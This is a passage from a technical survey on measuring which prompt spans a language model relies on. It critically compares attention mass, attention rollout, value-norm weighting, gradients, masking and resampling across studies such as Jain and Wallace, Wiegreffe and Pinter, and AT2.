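If the final position spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, a 60-token document would get 0.60 of the attention and a 5-token instruction would get 0.05. Summing attention over a span therefore favours long spans. In the idiom experiment, the gloss may have received more mass than the idiom partly because it was longer.

The mean per token favours short spans instead. If one decisive token in a 60-token document gets 0.20 of the attention and the others get none, the mean is only 0.003. Dividing the mass by the span's share of all tokens ranks spans in the same order as the mean, so it has the same weakness. Reporting the sum, the number of tokens and the largest single weight is more informative.

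Changing a word's capitalization can change how many tokens it takes. In Llama 3's tokenizer, "unbelievably" takes three tokens and "UNBELIEVABLY" takes six. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't explain their results, because capitalization schemes with very different total token counts had similar effects. Alternating case in the answer raised the answer's attention mass by 2.44 points when the surrounding text was in capitals and by 2.75 points when it was in lowercase, although the prompt's token count rose by 10.8% with capitals and 4.4% with lowercase.

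The total attention on the answer is the wrong number to compare because extra tokens inside the answer can raise it, and extra tokens elsewhere can lower it by drawing some of the attention. The capitals added tokens to the surrounding text, which could explain why the increase was slightly smaller.

The paper's better evidence comes from short sentences whose tokenization stayed stable. In these sentences, alternating case still raised the attention mass by 2.35 points, and capitals raised it by 0.54. The paper describes these sentences as having the same token IDs as the originals, which can't be literally true, because identical tokens would give identical attention. Presumably only the token count was the same.

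A span's position also affects how much attention it receives. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a question received much less attention from the final position when it came before an image than when it came after. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the strong bias towards the first token to the causal mask, and many models also attend more to recent text. Swapping the spans and averaging the results partly controls for position. This doesn't work for text that has to come in a fixed order, and moving a span changes which tokens can relay its content.

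A final distortion is that a position in a deep layer no longer represents only its own token. By layer 20, its vector has received updates from 19 earlier attention blocks. In the spare-key prompt, for example, some of the attention mass on the question may go to content that earlier layers moved there from the relevant sentence.

Restricting the measurement to a single layer does not solve this problem, whichever layer is chosen. The last layer makes it worse because its input vectors are the most heavily mixed. The first layer's input vectors are not mixed, but the vector at the final position does not yet contain the context needed to locate the relevant text.

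### Weighting by value norms

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$a_{nj}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Here $v_j$ is the value at position $j$ and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. This score corrects well for sinks with short value vectors. For example, a start marker with a weight of 0.90 and a vector length of 0.1 scores 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a length of 4 scores 0.20. Barbero and colleagues and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* both report short value vectors at sinks, which suggests that real sinks often resemble the start marker in this example.

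Weighting by length does not correct for similar content, however. In the earlier pair of heads, the average values all have a length of about 5. If $W_O$ leaves lengths unchanged, weighting the span's average by its length gives 3.0 for the similar values and 0.25 for the opposed ones, which is still a ratio of twelve to one in the wrong direction. Adding up lengths token by token also ignores that two tokens in a span can have large but opposite values that cancel.

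Calculating $m(\bar v_R - \bar v_S)$ from the extracted value vectors takes both problems into account. Multiplying the result by the output matrix, and then by the answer's unembedding vector minus its rival's, estimates the head's direct contribution to the logit difference if the final normalization stays fixed. The estimate covers only one head and leaves out changes in later layers.

### Attention rollout

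Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to deal with mixed content. It follows attention back through the layers to the original tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe its central step, which replaces each layer's table of attention weights $A$ with

$$R = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Multiplying these tables over all layers gives the share of the final position's vector that rollout assigns to each input token.

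In a small example with two identical layers, the final position gives 0.1 to a span, 0.8 to a relay token and 0.1 to itself. The relay token gives the span 0.9 and itself 0.1. Rollout gives the span

$$0.05 + (0.40 \times 0.45) + (0.55 \times 0.05) = 0.26$$

The middle term, 0.18, comes from the route through the relay token, and attention mass from the final position does not include it. The other two terms come from direct reading in the second and first layers, respectively.

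Rollout ignores the value vectors, so it can't distinguish a relay token that copied the span's answer from one that copied only its punctuation. All its terms are also positive, so it can't show one route counteracting another.

Sinks cause an even larger problem. Suppose every position gives the first token 0.5 of its attention in each layer. Attention makes up half of each rollout step, so each layer moves a quarter of the remaining relevance to the first token. After 32 layers, all other tokens together have only $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.0001, of the relevance. Rollout therefore assigns nearly all the relevance to a token that may add almost nothing to the output.

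### The residual-aware account of position bias

Herasimchyk and colleagues replace the fixed one-half with a measured quantity for each layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \text{attention update} \rVert}{\lVert \text{residual stream} \rVert + \lVert \text{attention update} \rVert}, \qquad R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

If attention adds little to the residual stream, $\lambda$ is small and most of the content stays at its position. In most of the models measured, $\lambda$ decreased with depth.

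They prove that, as layers are added without limit, rollout ends up entirely on the first token if and only if the sum of the $\lambda$ values grows without limit. The proof assumes bounded weight matrices, among other things. The original rollout adds one-half to the sum for every layer, so by this result it must collapse onto the first token in a deep enough model.

The theory predicts that, in models of ordinary depth, tokens near the beginning and end of a prompt have more influence than those in the middle. The causal mask shifts influence towards earlier tokens because attention can only reach backwards, while the residual stream and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards later ones.

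They compared these predictions with gradients on 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each. The gradients measure how much a small change in each input token affects the probability of the predicted token. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured influence.

| What the prediction includes | bloom-176b | mpt-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Attention and the residual stream | 0.91 | 0.88 |
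| Both, plus a simple content term | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 are strong evidence that any account of position should include the residual stream. However, the predictions use the causal mask, the positional encoding and the measured $\lambda$ values, but no information about the text, and they are compared with influence averaged over many texts. High agreement therefore shows that the method predicts the influence of a typical token at a given position, not that it can identify which sentence mattered in one prompt.

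The tests also used models with ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The finite-depth predictions do not yet work as well for rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use. The theory does not cover feed-forward blocks or the content of the values.

Using the measured $\lambda$ doesn't remove the sink problem either. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 in all 32 layers of the earlier example, the first token would still receive 81% of the total. The formula uses the size of the whole residual stream, so one token with a very large vector could also make $\lambda$ too small for all the others.

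The theory is more useful as a baseline than as a correction. An experimenter can average the attention mass at each position over many unrelated texts of the same length and format, then check whether a span gets more than the average for its position. This removes the average effect of position and part of the effect of length and attention sinks. A span above the baseline gets extra attention because of its content or its relation to the question, but the value vectors there may still hardly differ from those at other positions.

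## Controlled tests of attention as an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For example, if a model labels a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste", most readers will accept that this word decided the label. That makes the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

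*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a testable definition of faithfulness for scores that rank parts of an input. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, and the model must have been trained on the altered states that those interventions create. The second condition restates the out-of-distribution objection as a requirement. An ordinary language model is never trained with hidden spans, so attention mass would fail this definition even if it predicted occlusion scores perfectly.

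The best-known experiments date from 2019 and mostly concern the first condition. They used small text classifiers, not language models.

### Attention compared with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum:

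$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. They trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one inference task (SNLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For contrast, they trained an "average" version in which $h_t$ depends only on word $t$.

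They compared the attention weights in each text with two other scores. The gradient score measures how much a tiny change to a word would change the output while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

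| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

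The ranges cover the different predicted classes. Almost all the CNN correlations are statistically significant, but only because the articles are long, and a $\tau$ of 0.20 is still weak agreement.

Long texts also contain many words that hardly matter, and the arbitrary ranking of those words lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that the same noise affects gradient and leave-one-out scores, which still agree with each other much better. The average $\tau$ between them was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out scores on every dataset except SNLI.

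The high values in the last column are partly due to the design of the average version, which guarantees some correlation. Word $t$ affects the output only through $\alpha_t h_t$, so its gradient contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In the LSTM, word $t$ can affect the vectors at every position, so its gradient is a sum of contributions weighted by all the $\alpha$ values. A low weight on a word in the LSTM is therefore weak evidence about the word's total influence.

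### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the vectors $h_t$ fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For a negative film review where "waste" had a high weight, the median change in probability was only 0.006. Their plots show many texts where shuffling had little effect even though the top weight was large.

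They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured how far the weights differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. In the review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. In the eight examples printed in the appendix, the output moved by 0.001 to 0.006.

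The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights or replacing them with very different ones usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

The limit of 0.01 allows large changes in log-odds when predictions are confident. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 stays within the limit, although the log-odds drop by 4.6. Some predictions counted as "equivalent" may therefore involve a substantial change in the model's score, for the same reason that a log-probability drop can saturate.

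### Removing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier test by asking only whether attention ranks the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, as masking does within one head. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

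Removing only the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. In the models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class but removing a random one did not in about 8–12% of texts. The reverse was true in about 1–3%. But removing the top sentence left the class unchanged in about 86–91% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest this is because several sentences often carry enough information on their own, which is the repeated-fact problem from the span tests.

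They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They repeated the test in random order and in order of the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each weight would raise the predicted class's probability. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but more than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models whose encoder mixed context into the vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

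Part of this gap may arise because attention weights have no sign. Suppose three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contribute values of −1, 2 and 1 to a score that decides between two classes. The score is 0.3, so the model picks the positive class. Removing the item with the largest weight raises the score to 1.6, because that item favoured the negative class. Removing only the second item lowers the score to −0.43 and changes the decision. The gradient order starts with the second item, but removing items in attention order never changes the decision while any item remains. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might still identify items that push strongly towards any class.

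In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item ranked highest by gradient changed the decision less often than removing the item ranked highest by attention. The gradient ranking's advantage came from cases where changing the decision required removing several items.

Attention did best in models without an encoder, where each vector represents only its own word, and it matched or beat the gradient there. Decisions also changed after fewer removals with an encoder that mixed in only neighbouring words than with a recurrent encoder that read the whole text. This suggests that the recurrent encoder spreads the decisive information over many positions, so no small set of weights accounts for the decision.

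### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusions drawn from the search for alternative weights. The search detaches the weights from the part of the network that computes them and treats each text separately, so a single trained model might not be able to produce all the alternatives.

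They add that the search can vary the weights in many ways. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, which the model reduces to one score. Holding that score fixed and keeping the weights' sum at 1 are two constraints, so the weights can still move in 177 independent directions. Alternatives with exactly the same output are therefore certain to exist, whether or not the original weights mattered. They also note that the CNN questions, the most open-ended task, were considerably harder to manipulate by shuffling.

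Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the two-way classification tasks. The first replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word and retrained the model. On the two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so they excluded those tasks. If a model does not need attention, changing its attention does not test whether attention can explain predictions. The next table gives F1 scores for the other four tasks.

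| Model and source of attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
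| Word-by-word, copied from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second test retrained the LSTM with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. Attention varied little on SST but widely on diabetes summaries that the model should label negative, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on those summaries are less surprising. Two models can make the same prediction in different ways, so this variation doesn't make attention unfaithful, but it does make one model's attention a poor guide to how another uses the same text.

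In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the LSTM's attention weights and used them in a simpler model that processes each word without context. The simpler model did better on all four tasks with these weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words help with the task.

The fourth test answers their own objection to the per-text search. They trained a complete second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently, by minimizing

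$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention to differ more from the original. On IMDB, a model with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original attention still had an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes dataset, the score held at 0.775 with a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 with a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is often easy to manipulate, but conclude that the per-text search made it look considerably easier than it is.

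The adversarial weights were poor guides for the word-by-word model, except on anaemia (last row of the table). Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something an adversary cannot easily replace. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because weights do well on this test when they favour words that are informative on their own, and these need not be the positions a particular model relied on. For example, an LSTM can copy information from "waste" into the vector at "was" and then attend to "was". Its attention weights correctly identify the vector it read, but they are useless to the word-by-word model, which receives only the word "was" at that position.

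Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. Some researchers want a plausible account of a decision. Several such accounts can be acceptable at once, so finding another set of weights doesn't refute the first, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Other researchers want a faithful account of how the input led to the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that getting the same predictions from very different attention is a serious problem for these researchers, and say that their own adversarial models should concern them.

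The question of which part of a prompt a model relied on is about faithfulness, so the defence of attention as a plausible explanation doesn't help to answer it. The criticism of the per-text search still applies, though.

### Why use attention to rank words at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020) observed in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of this debate assumed the user was a developer who wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Other methods already exist for that purpose, including gradients, occlusion and propagation methods, which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer.

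Saliency methods, such as gradients, usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe only one point in it, where each vector may already combine information from several words. Reading attention weights takes little computation, but a gradient needs only one extra backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

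They also distinguish sensitivity, measured by the gradient, from saliency, measured by the gradient times the input. If an output contains the term $5x$ and $x$ is 0.01, the gradient is 5 but the term contributes only 0.05. A high gradient alone therefore doesn't show that a word contributed much.

They base their case on what each method measures, not on a new experiment. They acknowledge that occlusion can push inputs out of distribution, that some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and that one score per word cannot describe how words interact. Their argument shows that attention is the wrong default for ranking words, but not that any particular alternative is accurate.

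Attention still has other uses. Researchers can use it to study what particular heads do, and Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) also treats attention maps as useful in current research, as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

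### From a small classifier to a decoder

The 2019 results do not transfer directly to language models, because attention was close to optional in the classifiers tested. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) makes this objection, since setting all the attention weights equal hardly affected text classification. Bastings and Filippova recount that the same change substantially damaged translation. A decoder depends on attention even more, because its positions have no other way to exchange information. The finding that shuffling the weights often leaves the output unchanged is therefore the least likely of the 2019 results to carry over.

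Low attention can also be more informative in a transformer decoder than in an LSTM, where a word can influence its neighbours without receiving any attention. In a standard transformer, a span can have an effect only if some later position attends to it, though that need not be the final position.

The mixing problem carries over to decoders and probably gets worse with depth. Serrano and Smith found attention least useful when the encoder had spread information across the text. A decoder's attention layers spread information repeatedly, as the relay tokens in the shapes task showed.

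The argument about free directions also applies to individual heads. A head that reads 1,000 tokens, each with a value vector of 128 numbers, has at least $1000 - 128 - 1 = 871$ directions in which its attention weights can change without affecting its output. As with the classifiers, this shows that the weights are not unique, but not that they are unimportant.

Serrano and Smith also caution that counting changed decisions would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost anything might change the most probable token.

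*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) shows a similar gap between weight and effect in deeper networks, although it concerns layers rather than prompt tokens. It studies models that learn weights for mixing the outputs of earlier layers. At the final answer token, the feed-forward blocks gave 0.603 of their weight to the source called "current" and less than half as much to the original embedding. Yet removing the embedding lowered the answer's log-probability by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current source. Removing another source, with a weight of 0.085–0.099, had almost no effect.

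### Shifting attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to increase attention in pretrained decoders and see whether behaviour changed as predicted. They hypothesised that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) act as relays that help a model use earlier text. If so, attending to them more should help.

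They added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every head and layer. The table shows the change in their outcome measure in percentage points, where positive numbers mean improvement. Distances are in tokens.

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant change; best +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant change |
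| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 at distance 10 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at distance 15, −1.53 at distance 40 |

Dangal and Shakya report that the bias raised attention to function tokens by 16–24%, but the predicted improvement did not appear in three of the four models. They conclude that average attention reflects the computation without controlling it. However, the experiment has several weaknesses that make this conclusion much too strong.

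The reported 16–24% rise in attention is suspiciously small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.39, so if the other scores stayed fixed, a rise that small would mean function tokens already had about 80% of the attention, which seems unlikely. OPT's starting value in this check, 0.0113, also matches the paper's average for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included every kind of token. If so, it would not measure how much attention the function tokens gained. The check also covered only that distance, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

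The outcome is unclear as well. The results are in points of "degradation", which the paper defines only as the decline in attention with distance:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{attention at distance } d}{\text{attention at distance } 5}\right) \times 100\%$$

If the bias experiment used this definition, it measured attention rather than the model's predictions. The paper also doesn't describe a control that applies the same bias to an equal number of content words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of function tokens from general disturbance. The harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B is especially doubtful because its largest value came from a bias of 0.1, which multiplies the exponential by only 1.11, and the result is based on two seeds.

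Dangal and Shakya's second argument compares three models on a retrieval task. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%, where chance would give about 25%. Dangal and Shakya say the gap between OPT and LLaMA contradicts what one would predict from attention, but their own figures show that the models that kept more attention did better. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2. With only three models, which also differ in size and design, this doesn't show that attention caused the difference, but it isn't evidence against attention either.

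The pattern within each model fits their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention fell. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, as they acknowledge, so the right name may have become easier to tell apart from the others.

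## Studies that measure attention and removal on the same spans

The most direct way to test whether attention predicts the effect of removing text is to measure both for the same spans in the same model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this or something close to it. Their results differ, largely because they measure attention in different heads and layers.

### AT2: learning how much each head should count

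Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, begin with a weakness of averaging attention across heads, which is that every head counts equally. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-Mini names a kicker's shortest field goal from a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals. Two other heads attend to words that seem unrelated to the answer, but a plain average gives all three heads equal weight.

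Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns a coefficient for each head. It works in five steps:

1. Take a prompt and a response that the model has already written to it. Divide the prompt into sources, which are single tokens during training.
2. From the ordinary run, record each head's attention mass on each source, averaged over the positions that produce the response.
3. Keep or hide each source with equal probability, using an attention mask in all layers and heads. Record the probability that the model now gives to the original response, and repeat this for 32 random masks.
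4. Score each source by adding up its attention masses, each multiplied by its head's coefficient $\theta$.
5. Predict the result of each mask by adding up the scores of the visible sources. Adjust the coefficients until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the measured probabilities.

The score of a source $S$ is

$$\tau(S) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta^{\ell h}\, m^{\ell h}(S)$$

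For a one-token response, $m^{\ell h}(S)$ is exactly the final position's attention mass. AT2 starts training with equal coefficients, which give the plain average, so any difference from that average comes from training on the masked runs.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues train AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, AT2 needs no masked runs for a new prompt. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every response, so training AT2 takes about as many runs as using ContextCite on 2,000 responses. Scoring a new response with AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

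The main text describes a mask that hides tokens completely, but an appendix describes setting their attention scores to zero. A token with a score of zero before the softmax would still get some attention weight, so the appendix probably refers to the weights after the softmax.

The evaluation used 400 examples from each of four datasets, covering news summaries, questions about Wikipedia articles, web searches and HotpotQA. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 did better than both plain averaging and a gradient method that adds up the absolute gradients for each source. It did about as well as ContextCite with many masked runs. Plain averaging did badly on Phi-3.5-Mini while AT2 still did well, so that model's attention weights contained information that averaging lost.

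Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. The useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-Mini but spread over the whole depth of Llama-3.1-8B. A rule such as "use the middle layers" would therefore suit Phi-3.5-Mini better than Llama-3.1-8B.

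### What the linear datamodeling score rewards

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two scores. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the five highest-scoring sources are hidden. The other is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the same test of random removals that ContextCite faced. In symbols, it is the Spearman rank correlation, over many random masks, between

$$p(\text{response} \mid v) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \tau_i v_i$$

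where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

A moderately high LDS is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that hiding the instruction, the relevant sentence and the irrelevant sentence of the spare-key prompt lowers the answer's log-probability by 1, 3 and 0 nats respectively, and that these effects are additive. One head gives the three spans 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10 of its attention, and a second gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05. The table shows each head's LDS over all eight combinations of visible spans.

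| Scores | Instruction | Relevant sentence | Irrelevant sentence | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Average of both heads | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.78 |
| Second head only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The average ranks the wrong span first and still gets 0.78, barely more than equal scores get. Equal scores contain no information about the spans, but they do well because the answer tends to be more probable when more of the prompt is visible, and any set of positive scores predicts this.

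The size of this free credit depends on how many spans matter. If the effects $e_i$ add up and each span is hidden half the time, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between prediction and effect is

$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

When one span out of $K$ has the whole effect, giving every span the same score yields an LDS of $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.25 for 16 spans and 0.09 for 128. This LDS gets closer to 1 as the effect is spread more evenly across the spans. Judging whether an LDS is high therefore requires a baseline from the same prompts.

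Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) include such a baseline in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They apply the AT2 idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning about an image. They divide each image into regions of similar content (usually 16 to 128) and mask random sets of regions in all layers and heads. As with AT2, they use 2,000 examples with 32 masks each and learn one coefficient per head. The table gives averages over five kinds of task.

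| Method | LDS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop, Qwen3-VL-8B | LDS, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop, GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Plain average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient of the input | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because they are all positive. The 0.40 for plain attention is a small gain over that. Plain attention beats random scores by more on the top-5 drop, where the regions with the most attention matter about three times as much as random ones. But the regions ranked highest by the learned coefficients matter more than three times as much as those with the most attention.

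Both attention methods use the same weights, so the large gap between them shows how much accuracy is lost by averaging. The learned coefficients were little more accurate than the best of the slower methods, one of which reached an LDS of 0.71 on Qwen3-VL-8B. But they were much faster, taking 0.024 seconds for every ten tokens of output compared with 2.80 for the gradient.

Kang and colleagues learn their coefficients only from responses with a correct final answer. But they want users to be able to spot reasoning that has no basis in the image, which is probably more common in wrong answers. Different heads may matter in wrong answers, so an engineer using the method for this purpose should check its LDS on them separately.

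### Reasoning traces: two measures against a third

AT2 treats the effects of masking as ground truth and tests whether attention predicts them. Bogdan and colleagues compared both attention and masking with a third measure that does not use masking. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace from each problem, giving 20 traces with an average length of 144 sentences.

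The third measure is resampling. To find the effect of sentence A on a later sentence B, the researchers go back to the point just before A and let the model write 100 new continuations. They keep the continuations that replace A with a sentence that has a different meaning. A's effect is the probability that something like B appears when A is present, minus the probability that it appears when A is absent. The model writes every text in this test in the normal way, so the test avoids the out-of-distribution problem.

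Bogdan and colleagues say that their suppression test isolates direct effects because it keeps the words between A and B fixed, whereas resampling lets them change. "Direct" means something different for a final-position knockout. The suppression mask also stops relay tokens from reading A, so the test leaves out only A's influence on which words the model wrote next.

For the attention measure, they first looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are extreme. They call the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads and used the top 16. Unlike AT2's coefficients, this choice did not depend on the causal results, because it involved no masking or resampling.

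The next table shows the rank correlations, averaged over traces. The last column converts each correlation into the share of pairs that the two measures put in the same order (50% by chance), assuming a roughly normal joint distribution.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 | about 57% |
| The same, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 | about 62% |
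| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 | about 57% |

Suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. But 57% is not much better than guessing for someone who wants to know which sentence mattered in one trace.

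Noise probably explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. With 100 continuations on each side, the difference between two probabilities near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, so resampling cannot reliably rank small effects. If noise made up half the variance of the resampling scores and the suppression scores had no noise, the correlation without noise would be $0.20/\sqrt{0.5} = 0.28$. For that correlation to reach 0.8, noise would have to make up 94% of the variance of the resampling scores.

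A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. A sentence such as "Let me convert it to decimal first" can determine the next 50 sentences. Once those are written, hiding the first sentence may change very little, because the calculation continues from the latest line. The sentence therefore has a large effect on later ones when measured by resampling and a small effect when measured by suppression. This fits the higher correlation between the methods for nearby sentences, since the first sentence has shaped less text in between.

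The table does not show that attention and suppression agree with each other, even though both correlate with resampling at about 0.2. Two measures with correlations of 0.20 and 0.22 to a third can have almost any correlation with each other, from −0.91 to 1.00. The two rows also use different units, since each attention score is for a single sentence and each suppression score is for a pair.

Even two causal tests can give different results about which sentences matter. When the researchers interrupted a trace and forced the model to answer, calculation sentences shifted the distribution of answers the most. When they resampled instead, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects. Receiver heads attended mostly to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and very little to calculations. Attention therefore matched the resampling results better than the forced-answer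 results, and a study that used only forced answers might have concluded that attention was misleading.

### A heavily attended token that matters in the wrong layers

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a clear separation between attention and effect. Cramming compresses a text into a single learned vector. The researchers put the vector at the start of the input, freeze the model and adjust the vector until the model reproduces the text. The progressive version adds one token of the text at a time and stops when the model can no longer reproduce the text perfectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average.

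They then put such a vector in front of the original text and tested the model on HellaSwag, where it chooses the best of four continuations. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the full text was still in the prompt. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 512 questions.

The vector received 20–60% of the attention in some layers, which made that attention an obvious suspect. To test it, the researchers blocked attention to the vector in one layer at a time:

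- In the earliest layers, blocking it sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text. HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.
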